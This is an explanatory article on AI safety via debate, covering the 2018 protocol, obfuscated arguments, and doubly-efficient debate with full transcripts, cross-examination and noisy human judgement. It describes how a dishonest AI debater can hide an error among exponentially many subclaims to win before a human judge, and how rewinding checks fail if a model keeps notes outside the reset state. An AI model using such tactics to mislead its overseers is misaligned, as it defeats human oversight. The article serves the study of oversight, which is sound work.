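# Debate protocols that limit the computation an honest AI debater needs

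## What debate first asked of the honest side, and how obfuscated arguments defeat it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and attack each other's reasoning. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards what the winner did. The judge can know far less than either debater, as long as the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, can always show the judge that the other is wrong. Much of the theory of debate concerns when this condition holds, and the recent work focuses on how much computation the honest debater needs to win.

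Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system writes a large pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. No human has time to read every such change during training, so a second AI system reviews it and objects that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes what one outside library call in that trace does. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version. A person can now look up the version number and declare a winner without having understood the pull request.

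The judge's verdict on a version number counts as a verdict on the whole pull request only if the reviewer challenged its weakest point. If the reviewer knows the code is broken but cannot say where, a judge who sees only what the debaters bring up will side with the author.

### The 2018 protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The three hoped that self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself, would push both sides towards honesty. They based this hope on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but wrote that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

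"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Papers in this field call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any one of these turns might choose wrongly, so the exchange runs until one debater sees no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. This rule keeps the debate to one line of argument, a single path through the tree of all the points and counterpoints that bear on the question. This short path is evidence about the whole tree as long as both players choose their branches well.

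To find out which questions such a game could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, the usual mathematical standard for efficient computation. On its own, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater proposes a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. If a second debater can attack the solution and the two can keep replying to each other for a polynomial number of turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE.

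PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse its memory, so these problems may take exponentially many steps. They include perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves, and the simulation of a physical process over an exponentially long time, if a description of the process at any one moment stays short. Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE because each one can be rewritten as the question of whether Alice can win a game. She can win if she has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further move, and so on, until a quick check comes out "yes". The debaters play that game and the judge runs the check.

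In practice the game is one of repeated narrowing. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of 1,048,576 steps ends in a certain state. She also states where the simulation stands at the halfway mark. If her final state is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains a faulty step, and Bob says which. Alice gives the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after twenty halvings they disagree about one step, which the judge checks. (The trick needs a simulation without randomness. If chance enters at every step, a dishonest Alice can pick outcomes that each look plausible and together lead somewhere wildly improbable, and Irving and colleagues left that case open.)

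The *transcript* of such a computation or argument is its full record, every step of which a human could check. Each claim about part of the transcript splits into smaller *subclaims*. The *width* q is the number of subclaims per split, and the *depth* d is the number of successive splits, so a full tree has q^d leaves. The simulation has q = 2 and d = 20, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, of which the judge sees one. A useful protocol guarantees *completeness*, meaning that an honest debater defending a correct answer wins, and *soundness*, meaning that a debater defending a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent.

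Nobody has the source code of human judgement, so later theorists model it as a *judgement oracle*, a black box that answers a computation's yes-or-no question in a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret the computation around the oracle as a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, and each query as a question to a person.

### Who does the work

In the simulation debate, the judge checks one step. To know which half contains the fault, Bob must have run the simulation himself or have an equivalent shortcut, and the same holds for Alice when she is honest. Irving and colleagues granted both debaters "arbitrary computational power". In their example of counting the primes below 2^n, the debaters split the range in half n times, while the judge does some addition and tests a single number at the end. For n = 200, the debate takes 200 rounds, but the best counting algorithm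 they cite needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^30, which no machine will carry out. They acknowledged this, calling the complexity results analogies and adding that they did not expect tractable machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" could not test how much computation an honest debater needs either. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a classifier that saw nothing else. From six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. But each debater picked its moves by playing out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. That comes close to optimal play in a game this small, but debates on hard questions are too large to search this way.

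Theorists have since reduced the judge's share of the work to almost nothing. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the input and debate combined a judge must read to decide correctly. Suppose a circuit of s two-input logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or names one gate whose stated output does not follow from its stated inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for its output and two inputs. The judge therefore reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates, and 33 bits for a circuit of a billion.

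They apply the same device to the judge's own checking procedure and prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE (strictly PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a short table of hints for each input length). They summarize this as around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for an answer that depends on every bit of such an input. The maximum depends on the size of the checking circuit, and would be 43 for a circuit with n² gates. A person could read either number of bits in a minute.

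None of this reduces the computation the debaters need. The model's two provers have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists the case of computationally limited provers among its open problems. In the circuit example, Bob can find the bad gate by recomputing the circuit, which takes s steps. For a general PSPACE problem, the computation behind those few dozen bits may be exponentially long, and the theorem assumes Bob has completed it. Barnes, who had by then spent much of two years watching people play the game, told Filan (2021) in an interview that unbounded debaters were "a totally unreasonable assumption".

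### Debates between people

Her view came out of experiments that a team at OpenAI began in the second half of 2019. In these experiments, described in *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, two people who understood physics stood in for highly capable AI systems, and a layperson judged. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other had to defend a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target that high because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, not a slight statistical edge over some baseline.

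In the first debates, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team showed the results to crowd workers, then to better judges who could question the debaters, but even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably choose the right side. The dishonest side had learned to evade questions by pretending not to understand them, asking one of its own to regain control of the conversation, or repeating the most compelling part of its case. So the team imposed a structure. Each debater states a few short claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round is about one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate.

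Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. For example, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. When challenged on whether the displacement increases, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone, which made the claim true. When challenged on whether the water spills, the debater took it to mean the ice together with the air. The remedy was *cross-examination*. An AI debater, unlike a person, can be copied, so one can save a copy at the moment it makes a statement and question that copy later. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot know which meaning will help later. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the early rounds could play the copy, or both sides could agree to replay the debate from the disputed word. If the debaters have unlimited computation, cross-examination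 extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

A debater could also stall the game indefinitely by steering into pointless side questions, so choosing the branch came to carry a small score penalty, which an honest debater would win back on reaching the mistake. Barnes told Filan she thought changes of this sort had fixed the evasion and the ambiguity. All of these changes make it easier for an honest debater to steer the discussion to a flaw they have already found.

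A problem remained when nobody could find the flaw in an argument, because under the rules an argument that nobody can fault stands. In one session Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Her honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step failed.

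In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named the general problem in *Debate update*. An *obfuscated argument* is one that both debaters know contains an error, though neither can feasibly find it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could be built for every physics question they had been studying.

### A number with two secret factors

Arithmetic provides a clear example. Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can refute her without knowing any of its factors. For any prime N above 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so the number is composite. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of this check, is fast even for numbers hundreds of digits long, but it does not reveal the factors.

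Alice now defends her claim by splitting it into four subclaims. If a number has any factor besides 1 and itself, it has one no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is about 89.7. She therefore claims that there is no factor from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 45, none from 46 to 67 and none from 68 to 89. Her conclusion follows from these subclaims, so Bob can't object to the inference.

Exactly one of the four is false. The number is the product of two different primes, so one must lie below its square root and the other above it, or their product would be too small or too large. Only the smaller prime therefore falls in the range that Alice has divided, and it lies in a single interval. Here it is 83, in the fourth interval (8,051 = 83 × 97).

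With a number this small, Bob can find 83 by trial and error. But in RSA-2048, the published number that Barnes and Christiano use, the two primes are secret and 1,024 bits long, and the range up to the square root holds about 10^308 candidates. If Bob could quickly tell which of two intervals contains the factor, he could halve the range about a thousand times and read off the prime. So any fast and reliable way for Bob to win this debate would also be a fast way of factoring, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody having one. Alice does not know where the factor is either, and she did not need to know to cut the range into intervals.

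So Bob guesses. With q equal intervals he keeps the factor in play with probability 1/q, and after d rounds with probability 1/q^d. At ten intervals a round it takes 308 rounds to get down to one number, and his chance of arriving at the right one is 1 in 10^308. What happens instead is that the debate ends on some ordinary number, Alice says that it does not divide N, the judge does one division and finds that she is right, and she wins. A Bob with unlimited computing power would have beaten her, so the 2018 soundness guarantee is intact for him. It fails for any Bob that somebody could train. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose version of the example runs the intervals up to N itself, let Bob answer with probabilities, putting a chance of 1/q on each interval's being the false one.)

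Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular case would make a real debate fail. Bob can show the judge a proof that his primality test is correct. Alice can reply that the proof must contain an error she cannot locate, which has the same form as Bob's complaint. But the proof is short, and finding a mistake in it should be far easier than factoring, so a judge may reasonably take her failure to find one as a sign that there is none. This makes the two arguments look different, which was not so in the physics debates that worried Barnes and Christiano.

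### Why changing the rules did not help

Their method for building such arguments needs no cryptography. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first is. So exactly one is false, but nobody who is unsure about A knows which. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement for each, which leaves four claims of which exactly one is false. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims with one error, and twenty give more than a million. In a physics debate, the uncertain statements are plausible remarks about pressure or volume that an honest debater might have made.

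Even with a few extra errors, a random descent is very unlikely to end on one. Barnes and colleagues had already worked through a counting debate in which each random choice of branch discards about half of the remaining errors. With eight errors among the million leaves of a twenty-level tree, a random descent ends on one about once in 131,000 debates.

Banning arguments that look obfuscated would not work, because honest arguments for hard questions are also long and also collapse if a single step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and to favour the honest side at the leaves a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A separate debate on whether an argument is obfuscated does not help much either. The expert's grounds for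 suspicion tend to be hunches from experience, such as "energy arguments usually come out simpler than this one", which do not break down into steps a layperson could check. Cross-examination also fails, because Alice can answer every question consistently. She has committed to the whole argument in advance and, like Bob, does not know where it goes wrong.

The experimental evidence that obfuscated arguments can win debates is weaker than the rest of the case. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often such arguments beat honest debaters, and Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team built a number of examples and judged from them that a practised debater could produce more. The theoretical case does not depend on their judgment of physics arguments, because the logical recipe works at any depth and the factoring example fails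 only if factoring is easy.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust arguments small enough that random descent would find any flaw, and arguments robust enough that the conclusion stands unless many steps are wrong. For everything else, they concluded, a debater with limited computation lets the judge trust only what that computation could have verified outright. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions for which someone can write a polynomial-length proof that a fast randomized checker will accept. They also pointed out that with enough computation to check every step, one could skip the elaborate game, have both debaters write out their entire proofs, and run a model trained to imitate a human checker on them.

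## Doubly-efficient debate: checking an argument written out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a protocol close to Barnes and Christiano's fallback, in which both debaters write out their entire proofs. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Bob can work through the steps one at a time, so he never has to guess where the error is. Each honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem once. This works only if the argument, split into steps small enough for a person to check, is short enough to write down.

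### The definition

Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A protocol consists of one program each for the honest Alice, the honest Bob and the judge. The three quantities that describe it are the running time of each honest debater, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions the judge asks the judgement oracle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require two guarantees. When the true answer is yes, the honest Alice must get a yes verdict with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. When the true answer is no, the honest Bob must keep the probability of a yes verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does. Here c (completeness) is above one half and s (soundness) is below it. If nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. If the debate involves randomness, repeating it and taking the majority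 verdict widens the gap between c and s.

A debate is doubly efficient when the honest debaters run in polynomial time, the judge's time grows at most in proportion to the length of the input and of a single oracle question, and the number of oracle questions grows more slowly than the input, or ideally not at all. It is called "doubly" efficient because it limits the honest debaters' computation as well as the judge's, whereas the 2018 protocol limited only the judge's. The protocol must work even if Bob, the dishonest debater, has unlimited computing power, since the time limit applies only to the honest side.

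The term "doubly-efficient" comes from the study of delegated computation, where Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient interactive proofs. Someone with a weak computer gives a long calculation to a powerful machine they do not trust, and wants to check the result in far less time than the calculation took. The service would be useless if the powerful machine needed exponentially longer to prove the result correct than to find it. Doubly-efficient proofs therefore require the powerful machine (the prover) to run in polynomial time and the weak computer (the verifier) to run in roughly the time it takes to read the input. They involve a single prover and no opponent.

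Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe the debate as a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge says yes. The two guarantees mean that the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that a polynomial-time program can carry out and that wins more often than not against any opponent. This makes precise the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no amount of computation lets a dishonest debater win more often than not. The guarantees establish only that a good honest strategy exists, not that training will find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) attach the condition "if training succeeds" in the conference version of the paper.

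### Whose judgement the oracle stands for

Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which explains the paper and extends its model, uses the drafting of a law as an example. Robert Moses held no elected office in New York, yet he wrote statutes in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored them did not notice. To trust a statute drafted by a language model, expert lawyers would have to read all of it, and their work would produce just one training example. Debate would instead have an equally competent "anti-Robert Moses" find the key phrases.

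Checking the statute is then a computation that occasionally requires a judgement, such as whether a certain clause lets an official extend his own term. The debaters and the judge all have access to the judgement oracle, but only the judge's queries go to an actual person. A debater instead uses its own prediction of what a person would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a debater can make these predictions accurately on any question, but not that it reports them truthfully. A protocol in which the judge asks one question therefore needs one human answer per training debate, however long the statute.

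Once training is over, the debate still runs, but without people. The user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob does not object.

The protocol guarantees that the judge reaches the verdict people would have reached by checking every step. If people would misread the clause, the verdict will rest on the same misreading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list oracles that answer some questions wrongly among their open problems.

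### Why a single prover is not enough

Delegated computation avoids the need to train an opponent, but the techniques behind it stop working once a computation contains a black box. Shamir's theorem of 1992 shows that one untrusted prover with unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The arithmetic agrees with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but the formulas also have values at other numbers, such as 5 or 7,000, and the checker uses these extra values. Two different polynomials of degree 20 in one variable agree at no more than 20 points. A checker that tests a claimed polynomial at one random number out of a million therefore misses a false one with probability at most 20 in a million.

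This requires every part of the computation to have a value at numbers other than 0 and 1, and a human judgement has no such values. For example, a clause has no defined ambiguity when its third bit equals 7,000. A proof technique *relativizes* if it still works when everyone gains access to an arbitrary black box, called an oracle. Shamir's proof does not relativize, and his theorem is false with some oracles. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to matter for AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes this line in explaining its approach.

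A cleverer proof cannot fix this in general. Suppose a computation asks people a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. If a single prover lists the million answers and falsifies one, the output flips. A judge who asks people 1,000 of the questions again finds the false answer one time in a thousand. To find it half the time, he must repeat 500,000 questions. Chen and colleagues give this kind of sensitivity to a single answer as the intuition behind a theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out single-prover proofs that work for every oracle computation. A second debater who can predict the answers can point out the false one, so the judge needs to ask people only that question.

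Chen and colleagues get around the theorem for *robust* computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 1%, a prover must falsify more than 1% of the answers to pass off a false output, and a judge who checks 300 answers at random will catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. They also get around it when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a structure that can be given to a database but not to a person.

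They prefer this route because their protocols don't need debate's assumptions that the two models are equally able, that each has an incentive to attack the other, and that one of them is truthful. They also argue that a computation that relies on human answers should be robust to errors anyway, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people the same question can make it so. The Moses statute shows the limit of this repetition, because its danger lies in a few phrases among thousands. Catching this kind of error requires someone who knows where to look. Asking five people every question corrects for careless readers, but the questions about those phrases remain the same tiny share of the total, so a prover can falsify the answers to all of them and stay below any useful threshold.

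### Halving the computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with the deterministic case, in which the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. They treat it as a warm-up, closely related to classical results. Where people disagree, Alice states probabilities instead, and both debaters need more computation. Let T be the number of steps in the computation and S the memory it uses, in bits.

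Their Theorem 5.1 bounds the computation needed for the 2018 game of repeated halving. At each midpoint, Alice must give the complete state of the computation: the contents of its memory, its reading position, and what it will do next. Bob then picks a half, as before. At the end, the judge checks that every state Alice named is a possible state of the program and that the second of the last two states follows from the first in one step.

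An honest Alice runs the computation once and reads the states off her record, so the final step is correct whichever halves Bob picks. If Alice is lying, the stretch in dispute always starts from a state that does not lead to its claimed end, so whatever middle state she names, her claim about at least one half must also be false. Bob runs both halves to find a false one and picks it for the next round. His runs cover T steps in the first round and half as many in each later round, for a total of fewer than 2T.

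The honest debaters take O(T log T) time, where O(X) means "at most some constant times X". The log T factor comes from keeping track of a position among T places, which takes about log₂ T bits. The judge asks at most one question and takes O(S log T) time, because he reads about log T states of S bits each. In the best single-prover protocol for such computations, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, the verifier's time grows with S², and the protocol does not allow an oracle.

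The protocol saves the judge less work when the computation uses a lot of memory. Halfway through a literature review, for example, the state includes the notes on every study read so far, and the judge would have to read those notes about log T times. If a computation stores nearly everything it reads, the judge has to read about as much as if he ran the computation himself.

### Writing out the whole transcript

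Cross-examination removes the dependence on memory. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the judge, too, can question separate copies of the debaters, and he may read only selected parts of the record. With a language model, a second copy isn't needed because an operator can delete the earlier messages from the model's context.

The protocol of Theorem 5.3 takes one exchange. Alice outputs the full transcript of the T-step computation. Bob names one step t that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that step t depends on. The judge reads those entries and Alice's result for step t, then carries out the step, asking a person if it requires human judgement. Alice wins if her result is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

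Suppose the true answer is no but Alice's transcript ends in yes. Bob runs the computation himself and compares his transcript with hers line by line. Their last lines differ, so he can find the first line where the transcripts differ. Every line before it is correct, so Alice's result on that line does not follow from the entries it depends on. Bob names the line, and the judge sees the mistake. If Alice is honest, any step Bob names will pass.

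Each honest debater runs the computation once, so its time is again O(T log T). The judge's time no longer depends on the memory S. It falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of one oracle question, because the judge reads at most about l entries and needs about log T bits to find each one.

This example uses T = 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps, so log₂ T = 20, and ignores the constants. It assumes the worst case that Brown-Cohen and Irving allow for, which is T questions to the oracle. It also assumes that each question is 2,000 bits long, or about 250 characters of text.

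| Who checks, and how | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge runs everything himself | none | 21 million | up to 1,048,576 |
| Halving, with 10,000 bits of memory | 21 million | 200,000 | at most 1 |
| Halving, with 1,000,000 bits of memory | 21 million | 20 million | at most 1 |
| Full transcript with cross-examination | 21 million | 40,000 | at most 1 |

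At one minute per question, a million or so questions would take a person 17,476 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. In the debate, the person spends one minute. The debate doesn't reduce the debaters' work, since Alice and Bob each solve the whole problem. The additional factor of 20 comes from bookkeeping, which doesn't increase the number of judgements either of them has to predict. The honest debater's overhead is therefore modest compared with solving the problem directly, even if the opponent uses unlimited computation.

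This fits Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that a judge can trust debaters with limited computation only on claims that the same computation could have verified outright. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stay within that limit, but they show that debaters can do all the verification it allows while a person checks one step.

Every step of the transcript must be correct, though. The judge rules against Alice if the step Bob names is wrong, even if the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose an honest Alice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mispredicting each human answer, independently of the others. Over 1,048,576 questions she makes about ten mistakes on average, and she makes none in only about one debate in 36,000. A dishonest Bob who predicts people better than she does will nearly always find a mistake to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming accurate predictions on every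 question "may attribute too much power" to AI systems, and they leave open whether an approximate copy of human judgement would be enough for the debaters.

Cross-examination also requires the debater's copies to answer independently. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, apply a closely related method to a single model. The verifier restores a saved snapshot of the model before each new question, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. In their test on robust computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, a verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to limit a cheating prover's chance of success to one in a trillion, with no truthful opponent. They warn that the guarantee fails if the model can write to storage that restoring the snapshot does not reset. Likewise, if a debater's copies share a notes file, an answer can change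 to suit the challenge.

### When the debater has to find the solution

So far, both debaters follow instructions given to them. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants a meta-analysis on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She tells the model to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exams after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. The oracle decides whether a flaw is "clear". Alice carries out the plan and records her reasons for every decision, and Bob may object that she wrongly left out a particular study.

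More often, a user asks the question and leaves the plan to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by letting Alice begin with a *witness*, which is a proposed solution. For the caffeine question, the witness is a plan with a justification for each step. The debaters argue about a program that checks that every step's justification is clearly correct and then executes the plan. Alice writes the transcript of that program running on her witness, and Bob names a faulty step as before.

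The proof is almost the same as the earlier one. If a valid solution exists, the honest Alice presents it, and every step of the check is correct. If none exists, anything Alice proposes fails the check, so a transcript that ends in approval must contain a false step, which Bob finds by running the check himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this result as Theorem 7.1 with a debater time of O(T), but their proof runs the transcript protocol unchanged, which takes O(T log T) time.

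T now measures only the time it takes to check a solution. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has a witness, so the time spent finding it does not count, however long it takes. The honest side is therefore efficient in this extended sense only on problems where the model can already find a solution, and the debate adds a reason to believe it. A win for Bob shows that this particular plan fails, but in practice it does not show that no good plan exists.

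### An argument too long to write

The factoring example shows why obfuscated arguments cannot arise here. Suppose the agreed program tests whether 8,051 is prime by trying every possible factor up to its square root. Alice's transcript then has 88 divisions, one for each number from 2 to 89. To claim that 8,051 is prime, a dishonest Alice must falsely write that 83 does not divide it. Bob does the same 88 divisions, points to that line, and wins. Alice cannot use her earlier trick of claiming that a whole interval contains no factor, because she has to write out every division.

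For RSA-2048 the same program would need some 10^308 divisions, far too many for either debater to carry out. The question can still be debated because the remainder test takes only 2,047 squarings for a number of that size, and at most as many doublings, which both debaters can write out. A debate like this cannot start unless somebody knows a method that is short enough to write out and has steps people can check.

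Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. Their theorems cover computations that a person could verify by reading the full transcript, given enough time. They expect very capable AI systems may solve problems for which no transcript of reasonable length exists.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss a natural reply based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a human-checkable version of that reasoning should be at most polynomially longer than the original. The definition of doubly-efficient debate allows any polynomial increase.

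They accept the thesis but still find the reply inadequate, because the polynomial can be enormous. Suppose a model settles a question in 1,000 steps. If the length of the human-checkable version is the square of that, it has a million steps, as in the table's debate. If it is the cube, it has a billion, which would take a lot of computation but is conceivable. At the sixth power it has 10^18 steps, and a debater that writes a million steps a second would need more than 31,000 years. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention the hundredth power, which gives 10^300 steps.

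Exponents like these are more plausible than they look because of how language models acquire their skills. The post gives the example of a question whose human-checkable argument is about as long as the model's entire training dataset, while the model has learned shortcuts that take a tiny fraction of that time. A model trained on billions of sentences in a language may recognize at once that a phrase in a contract sounds wrong to a native speaker. A person who doesn't know the language would have to go back through those sentences to check that judgment step by step. Limiting the honest debater's computation to T log T doesn't help in such cases, because T is the length of the human-checkable argument, which the model never worked through.

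Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask for an intermediate model in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy even though nobody can write the full human-checkable transcript. Letting Alice argue in her own short steps and expand only the step that Bob disputes does not achieve this, because she can then assert steps that neither debater can evaluate, which allows obfuscated arguments again.

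## Doubly-efficient debate when human judgement is noisy

The full-transcript protocol relies on people always giving the same answer to the same question, but in practice they disagree. If seven out of ten lawyers would call a clause ambiguous, an honest Alice and an honest Bob who each predict one lawyer's answer can end up with different transcripts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the model to a random judgement oracle, which answers yes with a probability that is fixed for each question. Each reply is an independent draw, even when the question is repeated.

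The output of a computation that uses this oracle is also random. The correct answer is yes if the computation outputs yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it does so less than one third of the time. The theorems do not cover questions in between. At each step, Alice now states the probability of a yes instead of writing down the answer.

### Errors too small to point at

Suppose a program goes through T = 1,048,576 passages of law, asks one person whether each is acceptable, and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. Each passage gets a yes with probability 1 − 1.2/T, which means about one no in every 870,000 answers. The program therefore outputs yes about 30% of the time, so the correct answer is no. A dishonest Alice claims a probability of 1 − 0.4/T for every passage. If her claims were true, the program would output yes 67% of the time, so she wins. Each claim is off by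 only 0.8/T, which is less than one part in a million. Bob knows that every claim is slightly false, but whichever one he challenges, the judge would need several million answers to tell her figure from the true one.

This is the new difficulty. Errors of about 1/T at each of T steps can add up to a wrong conclusion, although no single step is wrong enough to expose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with it by an assumption about the program, the *Lipschitz condition*. Take a program M and the real judgement oracle O, and swap in any other oracle O′. Let δ be the largest difference between the two oracles' yes-probabilities on any one question. M is K-Lipschitz if the swap always changes M's probability of outputting yes by less than K × δ. (Prover–estimator debate needs a similar condition on subclaims, called stability.)

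Every T-step program satisfies the condition with a K of about T, and the program above needs a K about that large. If the probability of approval fell from 1 to 1 − δ for every passage, with δ very small, the probability that the program outputs yes would fall by nearly T × δ.

Suppose instead that the program's last instruction outputs yes if most of the answers are yes, and that 90% of people approve each passage. Lowering every probability by 0.1 or even 0.3 still leaves a majority almost certain over a million answers. A shift of about 0.4 is needed to overturn the result, and since the chance of a yes cannot fall by more than 1, K is about 1/0.4 = 2.5, however many passages there are. K is much larger when the vote is close, because a tiny shift can then change the result. If people split evenly on each passage, K is about 0.8 × √T, or 817.

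Many programs of the first kind can be repaired when a clear majority of people agree on each passage. The program can ask 171 people about each passage and use the majority answer. If at least 90% of people agree on every passage, a shift of less than 0.2 in the oracle's probabilities almost never changes any of the million majority answers, and K drops from about a million to 5. The transcript becomes 171 times as long. The correct answer in the example also changes to yes, which is probably what the program's author wanted, since the no came from rare mistakes.

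### A coin that neither debater controls

In the protocol for noisy judgement, Alice claims that the program outputs yes with probability at least 2/3. The debaters agree on a precision parameter m, equal to 150 × K rounded up, and go through the T steps in order. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes, given the earlier entries the step depends on.

To continue the computation, the debaters must draw a result from that probability. If Alice drew it herself, she could steer the computation by picking convenient results, the problem that the 2018 protocol left unsolved. Cross-examination lets them draw it fairly. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.71 and 0.62 give 0.33. If the claimed probability is 0.75, the entry is a yes,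 because 0.33 is below 0.75. Neither copy sees the other's number, so the result is uniformly random as long as at least one debater picks at random.

Bob may stop the debate at any step. If he never does, the last entry is the verdict and no person is asked anything. If he does, the judge checks only that step. The judge draws 192 × m² × ln 100 fresh answers to its question and compares the share of yeses with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two differ by less than 1/(4m), and loses otherwise. In the caffeine meta-analysis, Alice might leave out a study and claim that three quarters of people would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob stops her there, the judge sends the study to raters, and she wins if the share who see the flaw is less than 1/(4m) away from 3/4.

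An honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8m), and the judge's sample is equally accurate at least 98% of the time. When it is, their figures differ by less than 1/(4m), so Bob gains nothing by stopping her. An honest Bob estimates equally accurately and stops Alice only when his figure is at least 1/(2m) from hers. Her claim must then be at least 3/(8m) from the truth, so the judge's figure will normally differ from hers by at least 1/(4m), and she loses.

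Alice can still shade her probabilities by less than this. But the program could have produced the resulting transcript with an oracle whose probabilities are all within 1/m of the real ones. By the Lipschitz condition, switching to that oracle changes the program's chance of outputting yes by less than K/m, which is at most 1/150, even if Alice shades every claim in the same direction.

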